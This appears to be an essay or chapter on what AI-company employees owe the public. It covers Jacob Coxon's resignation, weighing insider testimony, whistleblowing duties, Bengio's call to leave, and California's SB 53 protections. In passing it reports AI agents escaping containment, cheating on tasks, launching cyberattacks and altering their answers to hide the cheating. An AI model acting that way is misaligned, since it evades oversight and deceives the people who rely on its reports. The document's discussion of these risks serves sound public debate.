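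Years of selection had also affected who worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, who might have sympathised with a cautious board, had left by 2021, and some people who shared their worries had never joined, so none of them were among the staff who could sign the letter.

Signing the letter also did not mean that someone trusted the strategy. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, helped remove Altman before signing it. He resigned the following May amid disputes over how much priority safety should have.

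The letter was strong evidence that the staff would leave, which is probably why it worked. It would have worked equally well if the staff had been wrong about Altman.

Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who signed the July 2026 letter about slowing automated AI development. Few employees risk much by signing something their own leaders have signed, so the letter is little evidence of who would defy those leaders. It does establish that concern about the pace extends beyond a few unhappy researchers, but it doesn't show what those who didn't sign think.

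### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two months after that letter, one researcher's resignation had far more effect on the public. Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X.

His posts made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives choose sensible words for the press but "express fear privately". He wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but carries on because it thinks nobody else will act responsibly. He judged that neither company was behaving responsibly, that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone, and that the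 remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

Some retellings changed his role or what he had said. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, which suggests he had tested the safeguards himself. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of an essay by Ian Duncan, moved the date of possible human extinction from the end of the decade to the end of the century.

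*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon put the difference down to timing, since AI models had recently escaped from their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres that year, and warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. This happens with both true and false claims, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

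### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Current employees of the companies soon supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make models do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct about what people there believe, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton also backed the account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said extreme caution was needed now.

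Hubinger's reply is good evidence for Coxon's claim about beliefs, at least among the people Hubinger knows. The claim is harder to extend to everyone who builds AI, because leogao had guessed the opposite about most of OpenAI's staff only a year earlier. Opinion may have changed after the escapes, or Coxon and leogao may have had different colleagues in mind, which is easy at a company with thousands of employees.

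The reply gives weaker support to the claim that the danger is that large, because Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate and not an experimental result. He was more favourable than Coxon about whether Anthropic is acting responsibly, and he kept his job there. His admission that there is no plan may be the most useful part of the exchange, because it concerns his own field and was awkward for a company about to sell shares. It also seems unlikely to be advertising, since investors would learn from it that nobody yet knows how to control the product. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

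Duncan's essay raises another doubt about this agreement. It traces the belief in extinction to a 25-year-old subculture and says that the people who assess AI's safety and the people they assess belong to one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. If that is even roughly true, two researchers who agree may be repeating conclusions they reached together years ago. The essay, which doesn't accuse Coxon of insincerity, argues for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside supervision, so that the public needn't rely on a few people's predictions.

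Speaking to CNN several days later, on 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he largely agreed with Coxon. Amodei had just published an essay on pacing AI development. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment work, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to* (2026). But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. Paddo argues that the two men agreed on the danger but disagreed about who should decide the response.

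A former pretraining researcher, the head of alignment science and the chief executive all thought that AI might kill everyone, but the researcher resigned while the other two stayed. Their shared alarm is a reason to take the danger seriously, but outsiders can't tell from their testimony whether the right response is a ban, a slower race or the race as it is.

### Coxon's motives and the response in Congress

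Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the charge that his warning was marketing for Anthropic's flotation. He had also denied in his posts that it was a marketing stunt. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, still called the warning a psychological operation.

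Critics also asked how much he could have learned in his short time at Anthropic, which estimates put at between six weeks and four months. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". The objection has some force against what he said about Anthropic, but it is much weaker for OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

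Coxon's announcement was also well organised. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo, which anyone with a message might arrange. Coxon then gave interviews, and told Wired that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency organisation. Fame will help with either, so he also gained something from resigning. But he could hardly have counted on 169 million views, since Sharma had drawn only one million views seven months earlier.

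The more serious complaint was that Coxon gave no specifics. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents, dates and examples of leaders ignoring a warning, so that regulators would have something to act on. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no non-public information about practices at either company. Confidentiality partly excuses the lack of detail. Forlini also saw a benefit in it, since other researchers might find it easier to speak if they didn't have to prove a case first.

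Politicians responded quickly anyway. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, which he had already been drafting. More than twenty members of Congress called for action, according to Huxiu. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Cruz was sponsoring a bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. It would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. Sponsoring it would be a remarkable change for Cruz, who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, but the account comes from a single outlet.

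Congress had learned few new facts about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had already left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. This time, a company's own head of alignment science had agreed in public within a day, and many voters were already angry about data centres. Coxon's resignation may have led to better policy, but its political success isn't evidence about how dangerous the companies are.

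### How much one exit says

Some employees of a large company will resign in alarm even if nothing is badly wrong, though people often take such a resignation as a sign that something is.

Suppose that a careful company has 5,000 employees, about as many as Anthropic. In any year each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving with a public warning, perhaps after an honest mistake or a quarrel with a manager. The chance that at least one of them does so is

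1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 63%.

Suppose employees at a reckless company are five times as likely to resign in alarm, a 1 in 1,000 chance for each. The chance that at least one of them does so is over 99%. An outsider who first thought the company equally likely to be careful or reckless, and then learned only that someone had resigned in alarm, should now be only about 61% confident that it is reckless, up from 50%.

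The outsider learns more by counting the exits. The careful company should expect one a year and the reckless company five. If exactly five people left in alarm, independently of each other, the odds would be more than 50 to 1 that the company was reckless. If the outsider somehow knew there had been exactly one, that would be reassuring, because that happens in 37% of years at the careful company and in only 3% at the reckless one.

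Real exits are harder to count. Some people leave quietly because they have signed an agreement or don't want the attention, while journalists report the most dramatic departures. Exits also cause other exits, so five friends who resign in the week after a famous colleague does may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The calculation only shows why an outsider should spend more time on what a departing employee said than on the fact that they left. It can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is reckless, because nobody knows the true rates for AI companies.

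### Weighing an insider's statement

A statement is good evidence if an insider would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

An outsider can start with what the speaker could see. Coxon could observe how fast models were improving and how his colleagues talked about the danger. David Robinson worked much closer to the safety decisions. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had quit by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Someone in that job could know which test results arrived before a launch, which of them the published report left out, and who asked for the changes. Robinson's word should therefore count for much more than Coxon's on whether OpenAI's reports can be trusted, though neither was especially well placed to know whether China would slow down if America did.

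But "broken" is as vague as anything Coxon wrote, and a company can answer it just as vaguely. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. If a departing employee instead said that the company published its report on a model four days before the testers had finished, the company could deny this or produce the test logs, and anyone who invented the story would risk quick exposure. Such a statement can be specific without revealing anything about how the model works. Claims about strategy are harder to make specific, because no log can show whether racing is wise, but the speaker can at least say what evidence would change their mind.

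What a speaker loses or risks by speaking also matters, as it did for Daniel's warning. Coxon's lost equity is a good reason to believe he was sincere, but a much weaker reason to believe he was right, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Insiders who stay can take risks too. Hubinger risked annoying his employer shortly before its flotation, although he risked less than he would have at a company whose chief executive didn't say similar things.

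Criticism of a company is more credible when current employees agree with it, because critics are usually more likely to leave. In the invented company, critics were 71% of those who left but only 22% of those who stayed, so another critical former employee adds little. A current employee who confirms the charge adds more, and also has more to lose. It matters that they confirm the same charge. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", which leaves it unclear whether he accepted the part about a ban. Agreement also counts for more if the employee works on a different team and has separate evidence, because close colleagues may share a mistake.

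The same questions apply to reassuring statements. An employee who says that the company takes safety very seriously may be sincere, but the claim is easy to make, nobody can check it, and the colleagues most likely to disagree may already have left. A statement like "My team asked for a three-week delay in May and got it" is much better evidence, even from someone with a lot of equity.

Ruth's colleague says their company skipped an evaluation it had promised. That claim could pass most of these tests if the colleague named the evaluation and the release date and said whether they had seen the log themselves. An employee on the team that keeps the logs could then confirm or refute it in a few minutes. If Ruth and the colleague said only that the leaders were reckless, her friend the schoolteacher would have no way to check their opinions, though both were sincere.

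## What employees owe the public

Ruth has found no wrongdoing at her company. She has a colleague's story about a skipped evaluation, which she hasn't checked, and she has doubts about the strategy. Her friend the schoolteacher never agreed to run the company's risks, and might reasonably think that Ruth owes the public something. That could mean any of four duties:

- to investigate what her work supports
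- to object inside the company
- to speak outside it
- to leave

An employee can have one of these duties without the others, though people often treat them as one and assume that anyone with real doubts would resign and call a newspaper. An accountant who joined an AI company last month may have no duty to speak publicly, but should probably still find out what the company is building.

Employees have all four duties partly because they contribute to what the company does. Ruth's friend may be just as worried about AI, but the friend's work doesn't make any model more capable or any company look more careful. The duties differ more in their limits. Ruth's time and access limit what she can investigate, and her promises limit what she can say. Whether she should leave depends a lot on what would happen to her work if she did.

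### How much to find out

In the argument over Samin's charges against Anthropic, a commenter posting as TsviBT claimed that employees have a strong duty to check what they are working for. The critic mentioned earlier disagreed, doubting that most employees could usefully second-guess Anthropic's leaders.

TsviBT wrote that people have a moral obligation not to be "eaten" by certain processes, such as a company that pretends to worry about extinction to win money, staff and approval from people who do worry, and then acts against their aims. The critic replied that he had no such obligation. At 23 he had agreed to work on a secret project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He knew secret work could distort his thinking, and he still believes taking that risk is sometimes sensible.

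TsviBT agreed that people may take such risks, but compared employees' duty to the duty not to cause anyone's death. That duty requires someone whose actions could significantly affect the danger to remove most of it, stay out of the situation or at least warn others clearly, but it doesn't require people to spend all their energy making deaths slightly less likely. TsviBT argued that employees likewise owe "due diligence" on whether their company is working towards something terrible, and should call out leaders who lobby against regulation. TsviBT added that Anthropic's staff might already be doing so.

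The critic also argued that weak pressure from staff had sometimes been good, and gave Anthropic's decision to push the frontier as his example. TsviBT asked for an argument that this had been good. Even if the critic is right, his example gives employees a reason to be careful about pressing their leaders. It doesn't give them a reason to know less, since employees who had looked into the question might have agreed with the leaders.

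The example of the secret project also leaves out who is harmed by a mistake. A young researcher who wastes two years on a useless project mostly harms himself. If Ruth's leaders mislead her, her tests may help a reckless company look careful, and people who never agreed to the risk could be harmed. So TsviBT seems right that the duty exists, though the critic is right that it has limits.

A rough calculation suggests where the limits are. Suppose Ruth is 80% confident that her work does 10 units of good a year, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it mostly makes a dangerous company look safe and does 20 units of harm. On average, her work is worth

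0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units a year.

A week of investigation takes about 2% of Ruth's working year, so she gives up about 0.08 units. Suppose that, if her work is harmful, the week has a 5% chance of revealing this in time to prevent a year of harm. The week then saves 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.2 units on average, which is more than the 0.08 she gives up. If the chance were only 1%, it would save 0.04 units and wouldn't be worth the time. Ruth should therefore make the quick checks that could well reveal a problem, but she needn't give up her evenings for years. The calculation also assumes that she would act on bad news, since the week would be wasted if she stayed regardless of what she found.

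An employee's duty to investigate doesn't give her the right to open another team's files. She can ask the team that keeps the logs whether anyone ran the missing evaluation. She can also share the work, since TsviBT granted that much of the responsibility may fall on a community or on the people an employee defers to. But somebody still has to do the checking. If 5,000 employees each assume that a better-informed colleague has looked into the company's lobbying, nobody may have checked it.

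### Exit, voice and loyalty

If Ruth is worried after her checks, she can quit or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railways could fall back on public money, so losing these customers didn't force them to improve.

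The same could happen at an AI company with plenty of investors and applicants. If its most worried researchers leave and it replaces them easily, its leaders lose the people most likely to object and hardly miss their work.

Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes a member slower to leave an organisation. It can do good by keeping her there long enough to object. But leaders listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so an employee who could never imagine leaving has given up most of her bargaining power.

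Hirschman saw this problem among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened to them, and continued the policy. The officials could also tell themselves that the policy would be even worse without them. This reason for staying is dangerous because it seems stronger as the policy gets worse. A safety researcher whose colleagues good-naturedly expect her to object should perhaps check when her objections last changed a decision.

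Ruth's duty to object inside the company is fairly easy to justify. The leaders can fix a problem before it hurts anyone, and she breaks no promise by telling them. She could ask what evidence they have that the rival is more reckless, and what they would have to learn before they slowed down. She can't say that objecting is useless if she has never tried it, but she doesn't have to repeat her objection at every meeting once the leaders have understood it and given a real answer.

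Hirschman also noticed that exit doesn't always let people escape the harm an organization causes, which matters for AI. A customer can get away from a bad railway by no longer using it, but an employee who leaves a company that may cause a global catastrophe is in as much danger as before, and so is everyone she cares about. In such cases, Hirschman thought, the real choice is between voice from inside and voice from outside after leaving. If Ruth resigned without giving a reason, the company would lose her labour, but nobody would learn why she left.

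### When whistleblowing becomes a duty

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known conditions for whistleblowing. On his account, an employee may go public if:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has then exhausted the other channels inside the company, going as far as the board if necessary.

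She must go public if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

Ruth doesn't meet the conditions for permission, because she hasn't yet raised her doubts with anyone. If the board heard her out and rejected them, she might then be permitted to go public if racing will do serious harm, but she is unsure whether it will. She wouldn't be obliged to go public, since she has no document that could convince an impartial observer that the rival is no more reckless than her own company.

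De George reached a similar conclusion in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He argued that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public, partly because engineers have no special expertise in how much risk is acceptable. AI researchers are in much the same position when they judge a strategy. These conditions still allow Ruth to tell her friend that she finds the public case for racing weak, because she would be giving an opinion without disclosing anything.

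One difficulty with the conditions is that an objection may take weeks to reach the board, while a company can release a model in days. Another difficulty is that one employee's evidence is rarely enough to change a company. If 20 researchers each held one damning document, each could truthfully say that her document alone would achieve nothing, so on De George's account none of them would have to speak.

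In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis objected that such theories get the source of the duty wrong. Whistleblowers often suffer a great deal and prevent very little harm. One of his cases was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Boisjoly testified about the decision after the astronauts had died, so his testimony couldn't save them, but it still seems that he had a duty to tell the truth about it.

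Davis concluded that the duty comes from complicity. Roughly, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for the public, when:

- She learned it through her work for an organisation that she belongs to voluntarily.
- She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
- She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent.
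- These beliefs are justified and true.

Ruth thinks racing may be a mistake, which is different from thinking it is morally wrong. She could come to think it is wrong if she decided that no private company may impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it. She would then have a reason to stop contributing, to avoid being complicit. But she would have little to reveal, because the company races openly and her job has taught her nothing hidden about the race that the public needs to know.

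The skipped evaluation could change this. Suppose Ruth asks about it and learns that nobody ran it, although the company's public report says it followed its safety framework and cites her cheating tests as evidence of its care. Her honest work then makes a false statement more believable. Davis would say that she must reveal the truth even if she expects it to change nothing. De George would have her go to her manager and then the board, and would require her to go public only if she could prove the claim and expected going public to do some good.

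Davis's appeal to complicity explains Ruth's duty well. But it oddly implies that a cleaner who happens to see the same log on a screen has no duty to mention the false report, because he contributed nothing to it, even if one safe phone call could prevent a disaster. It seems better to base the duty on both complicity and the ability to prevent harm. People should stop a serious harm when doing so takes little effort or risk, and should accept a greater sacrifice to correct a wrong they are helping to commit.

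### Keeping secrets without misleading people

Ruth promised to keep the company's secrets, and that promise would matter morally even if there were no penalty for breaking it. Her colleagues speak frankly because they trust her not to repeat what they say. Some secrets, such as how to steal a model or get around its safeguards, could help someone do serious harm. If she leaked material whenever she disagreed with a decision, the company's leaders would probably stop telling safety staff about their decisions.

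But a promise of confidentiality can't oblige anyone to help conceal a grave danger. Even when Ruth has good reason to break her promise, she should disclose only what the recipient needs. An outside body could look into the missing evaluation if it knew the name of the test and the release date, without needing the test questions or the model's training method.

It is harder to say whether employees owe the public their opinions. In an online debate about whether safety researchers should state their views publicly, one participant, who had written a book arguing for a global ban, said that warning of "lots of risk" is very different from asking governments to shut down every AI company, including one's own. He reported that several elected officials had noticed that nobody at the companies was asking for a shutdown. He thought that if even 12 respected researchers at one company did so,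 it could become easier for their colleagues, and eventually their leaders, to do the same.

Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, expected much less from public statements. Prominent scientists had already made them, and he would have been shocked if more than 50 employees joined in. He thought a well-argued internal memo would probably achieve more. Public statements could lead senior executives to see safety researchers as troublemakers, making it harder for the researchers to influence the most important decisions. A company might also stop arranging interviews for a researcher who used them to criticise the industry.

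Nanda admitted that someone who hears him on a podcast and assumes he is saying everything he thinks may draw the wrong conclusions, though he thought listeners should expect a company's employees to hold back. The author replied that researchers should leave and say why if their company wouldn't let them mention, even in passing, that they would prefer everyone to stop.

More than 1,300 employees later signed the July 2026 letter on automated AI development, but they made a milder request: that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the frontier (Fortune, 2026). The number of signatures suggests that many employees will speak publicly if they can do so together and in careful language. It doesn't show that Nanda was wrong about how few would ask for their own company to be shut down.

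Individual employees can also say quite a lot. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his views on safety-focused people working at frontier companies. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself. One former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of talking publicly while employed there, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete worth fearing. The researcher suggested that employees look for things to say that a company couldn't punish without being obviously unjust.

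Ruth probably has no general duty to announce her opinions, but she does have a strict duty not to mislead people. If she gives a cheerful interview about her tests for cheating, listeners may reasonably assume she thinks the company has the danger under control. She could correct that in one sentence by saying she is proud of the tests and still doesn't know whether anyone should be building these models so quickly. If the company won't let her say that, she can turn the interview down.

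### Yoshua Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's models possible, published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). Written out as premises, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. The companies are building increasingly capable systems that nobody knows how to control.
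2. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. Neither the United States nor China, nor any company, is ready to build such AI safely, so it is no answer to say that one of them must get there first.
4. Governments are unlikely to regulate enough in time.
5. People outside the companies are working on safer kinds of AI, and they need time and staff.
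6. So researchers who truly prioritise safety should leave.

The premise about control is well supported. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Hubinger has also admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

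Safety work can be valuable without slowing anything, so the premise about it is weaker than it looks. A researcher who makes a model half as likely to escape has reduced the danger even if the company releases it on the same day. Bengio would need to add that safety work does little to reduce the danger in this way, or that it does more harm than good by making the race look acceptable. Both claims could be true, but that probably varies from project to project.

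Bengio's rejection of the race argument also doesn't account for how much the companies differ. Two companies can both be unready while one is much more dangerous than the other, and the earlier inequality depended on the size of that difference. He makes a stronger point when he says that each American company claims to be the only one that will use the technology morally, since they can't all be right.

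Part of the alternative he offers is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that won't scheme and will respect safety instructions. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and he asks readers of his letter to join efforts like it. He is open about his connection to LawZero, but it gives him an interest in those readers leaving their jobs. LawZero has not yet shown that its approach works for the most capable models.

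The most personal part of the letter is about his own motivated reasoning. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He could no longer believe these things after ChatGPT came out.

Bengio's account should make employees suspicious of a conclusion that lets them keep a job they love. But it doesn't show that the conclusion is false, and people can also have selfish reasons to leave, such as relief from guilt or the chance to become known for their principles. Bengio was more cautious in an earlier essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He asked how generally rational colleagues with shared humanist values could disagree so strongly about the danger, and argued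 for more humility. The same humility seems right when judging whether employees should resign.

Ruth can test her reasons for staying by imagining that she works at a university and her current company offers her the same job today, with a good salary but no shares. If she would turn it down, she may be staying mostly because of what she would lose by leaving.

### The case for staying

Bengio says he isn't judging people who stay, and concedes that they have "real reasons". The main one he gives is that employees have vastly more information and resources than the public to do some good with.

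That access is more valuable when a company doesn't release its strongest models. An outsider can't study how an unreleased model cheats, or suggest a safeguard for a system that nobody outside has heard of. Some employees also stay so that they can raise the alarm in an emergency, but this reason is less convincing for most of them because companies tend to reserve the most sensitive information for senior staff. A whistleblower can usually make only one dramatic disclosure before losing access, and may wait for better evidence until it is too late. The public may also see little significance in something a researcher considers an obvious danger.

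Employees can also influence the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, partly because of growing concerns, including those in the July letter. This is some evidence that staff who stay can affect even large decisions, although the incidents alone might have been enough. The companies were reportedly also working on more powerful models at the same time.

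Employees can justify staying at an AI company by their influence over its strategy only if they try to use that influence. Bengio quotes an interview in which Coxon, after resigning from Anthropic, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his former colleagues. They accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on trying to make their own work safe. That work may be useful, but doing it is not an attempt to change the company's strategy.

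The last argument is that someone less careful would take the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, a chemist with a family to support. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked George's responsibility for what he himself does, and that George can't treat his deepest commitments as one more consequence to weigh.

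AI safety researchers differ from George because many of them are trying to make the product less dangerous. The argument fits capability researchers better, but it is weaker in practice than it sounds. Companies usually hire the applicant they expect to do the job best. If the next applicant would have been slower, the person hired has sped up the work, which is harmful if speed is dangerous. Some employees also say that anyone could do the capability side of their job but nobody else would be as careful. Both claims could be true, but they are very convenient for those employees to believe.

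The calculation also changes if many people leave together. If every safety researcher followed Bengio's advice on the same day, the companies would keep their models but have far fewer people watching them. A mass resignation might shock governments into acting, which no single departure is likely to do. Nanda doubted it would do as much as people hope. Many employees whose job is to make products follow instructions don't think much about extinction and wouldn't quit, and a company could present them to legislators as its alignment staff.

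### Joe Benton's third course

Employees who leave an AI company can continue their work elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join the evaluator METR, so he was no longer an Anthropic employee when he publicly backed Coxon's account in September. He explained his move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

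Benton describes safety researchers he knows who want to do the right thing but feel that their companies are trapped, because stopping would let less conscientious people take their place and continuing might mean taking part in enormous harm. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that luck was part of the reason Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

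Benton thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a success, and he was optimistic that people could build the technical tools to do it. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law, and governments lacked the political will to step in. He doubted that governments would develop it while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hoped that at METR he could help show that independent checks are possible.

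This move avoids some of the problems with both staying and leaving. Benton no longer helps a company build frontier models, but he can still use what he learned about how safety work goes wrong, and he may be able to examine several companies. But he gives up the chance to change Anthropic's models directly, and he presumably still has to keep the secrets he learned there. Anyone who makes such a move should also deal with any shares they still hold in their former company, because they would have a conflict of interest when evaluating it.

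Whether Ruth should do the same depends on who would replace her. Suppose she catches 8 serious flaws a year, and her replacement would catch 6 a year but start only after the job had been vacant for six months. Her leaving would let 5 extra flaws through in the first year and 2 in each later year. Suppose also that at an evaluator she would catch 3 flaws a year that everyone else, including the person it would have hired instead, would miss. If she left, the total number of flaws caught would be lower at first, equal after three years and higher from then on. But if her replacement would catch only 3 flaws a year, the total would stay lower. Ruth can't know these numbers, but she can ask her manager how long it took to fill the last vacancy on the team, and ask the evaluator what work it lacks the staff to do.

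### How duties vary with role and seniority

An employee's duties grow with how much her work contributes to the danger, how much she knows and how much she could change. Capability researchers contribute most directly to the speed of the AI race, so they should investigate the company's strategy at least as carefully as safety researchers do, though they may be less inclined to. Someone who maintains the payroll system contributes so indirectly that an afternoon's reading may be enough.

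Safety researchers have a particular duty not to let the company use their reputations to mislead people. Legislators may think a company can't be very reckless if so many worried experts work there. An expert who privately thinks the company is reckless helps create that impression, even if everything she publishes is true. Policy staff owe legislators an accurate account of what a bill would do, and can't excuse a misleading one by saying they don't understand the models.

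Senior employees owe the public more because they can see more and can often act without breaking a confidence. The head of a safety team can refuse to sign an assessment, while a junior researcher on the team may not know there is one to sign. Senior staff have also often earned enough to live on for decades, so losing a job would harm them less than it would harm a new employee whose right to stay in the country depends on it. A new employee can reasonably start by taking her worries to a trusted manager, but a manager who hears the same worry from five people has a responsibility to raise it.

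Ruth is in between, because she doesn't decide what the company releases, but she designed the cheating tests and knows how the company uses them. She should ask about the missing evaluation before the company next cites her work as proof that it is careful. If the answer is bad, her manager and whoever approved the report also have a duty to act. The person who approved it knew more than Ruth did and could have stopped it with an email.

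## What whistleblower law protects and what it leaves out

Ruth asks about the missing evaluation, and her manager tells her to drop it. Whether she can safely take the matter further depends on what she discloses and to whom.

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Ruth would be whistleblowing if she told California's attorney general that the company had skipped a test it promised to run. Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, whatever the information shows. If Ruth sent a reporter the name of an unreleased model because she was proud of it, she would be leaking but not whistleblowing. If she sent the log of the skipped test, she would be doing both. Signing an open letter in favour of slower development is public dissent, which may reveal nothing new. Jacob Coxon's posts were mostly public dissent.

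An employee who thinks the company's strategy is reckless might do any of these things. But most whistleblower law is meant for people who can point to a broken rule or a specific danger, so it may not protect her even if she has a moral duty to speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned that February, told a Senate hearing that people who refused would lose all their equity and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed (San Francisco Public Press, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*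 (2026).

The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

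- stop using contracts or equity to prevent criticism about risk
- give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let current and former staff discuss the risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Existing law meets these demands only in part.

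### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It has two levels of protection, which depend on the employee's job.

California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 made these reports more useful by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Before SB 53, an employee who revealed that a company had ignored its framework might have been reporting only a broken promise rather than a violation of the law.

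"Covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must result from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

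- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

Ruth, who tests models for cheating, is probably covered, but Daniel, the engineer, may not be. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says a court could read "covered" to include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes.

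Ruth can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect her if she tells the public, even in an emergency. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

If the company punishes an employee who made a report, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues.

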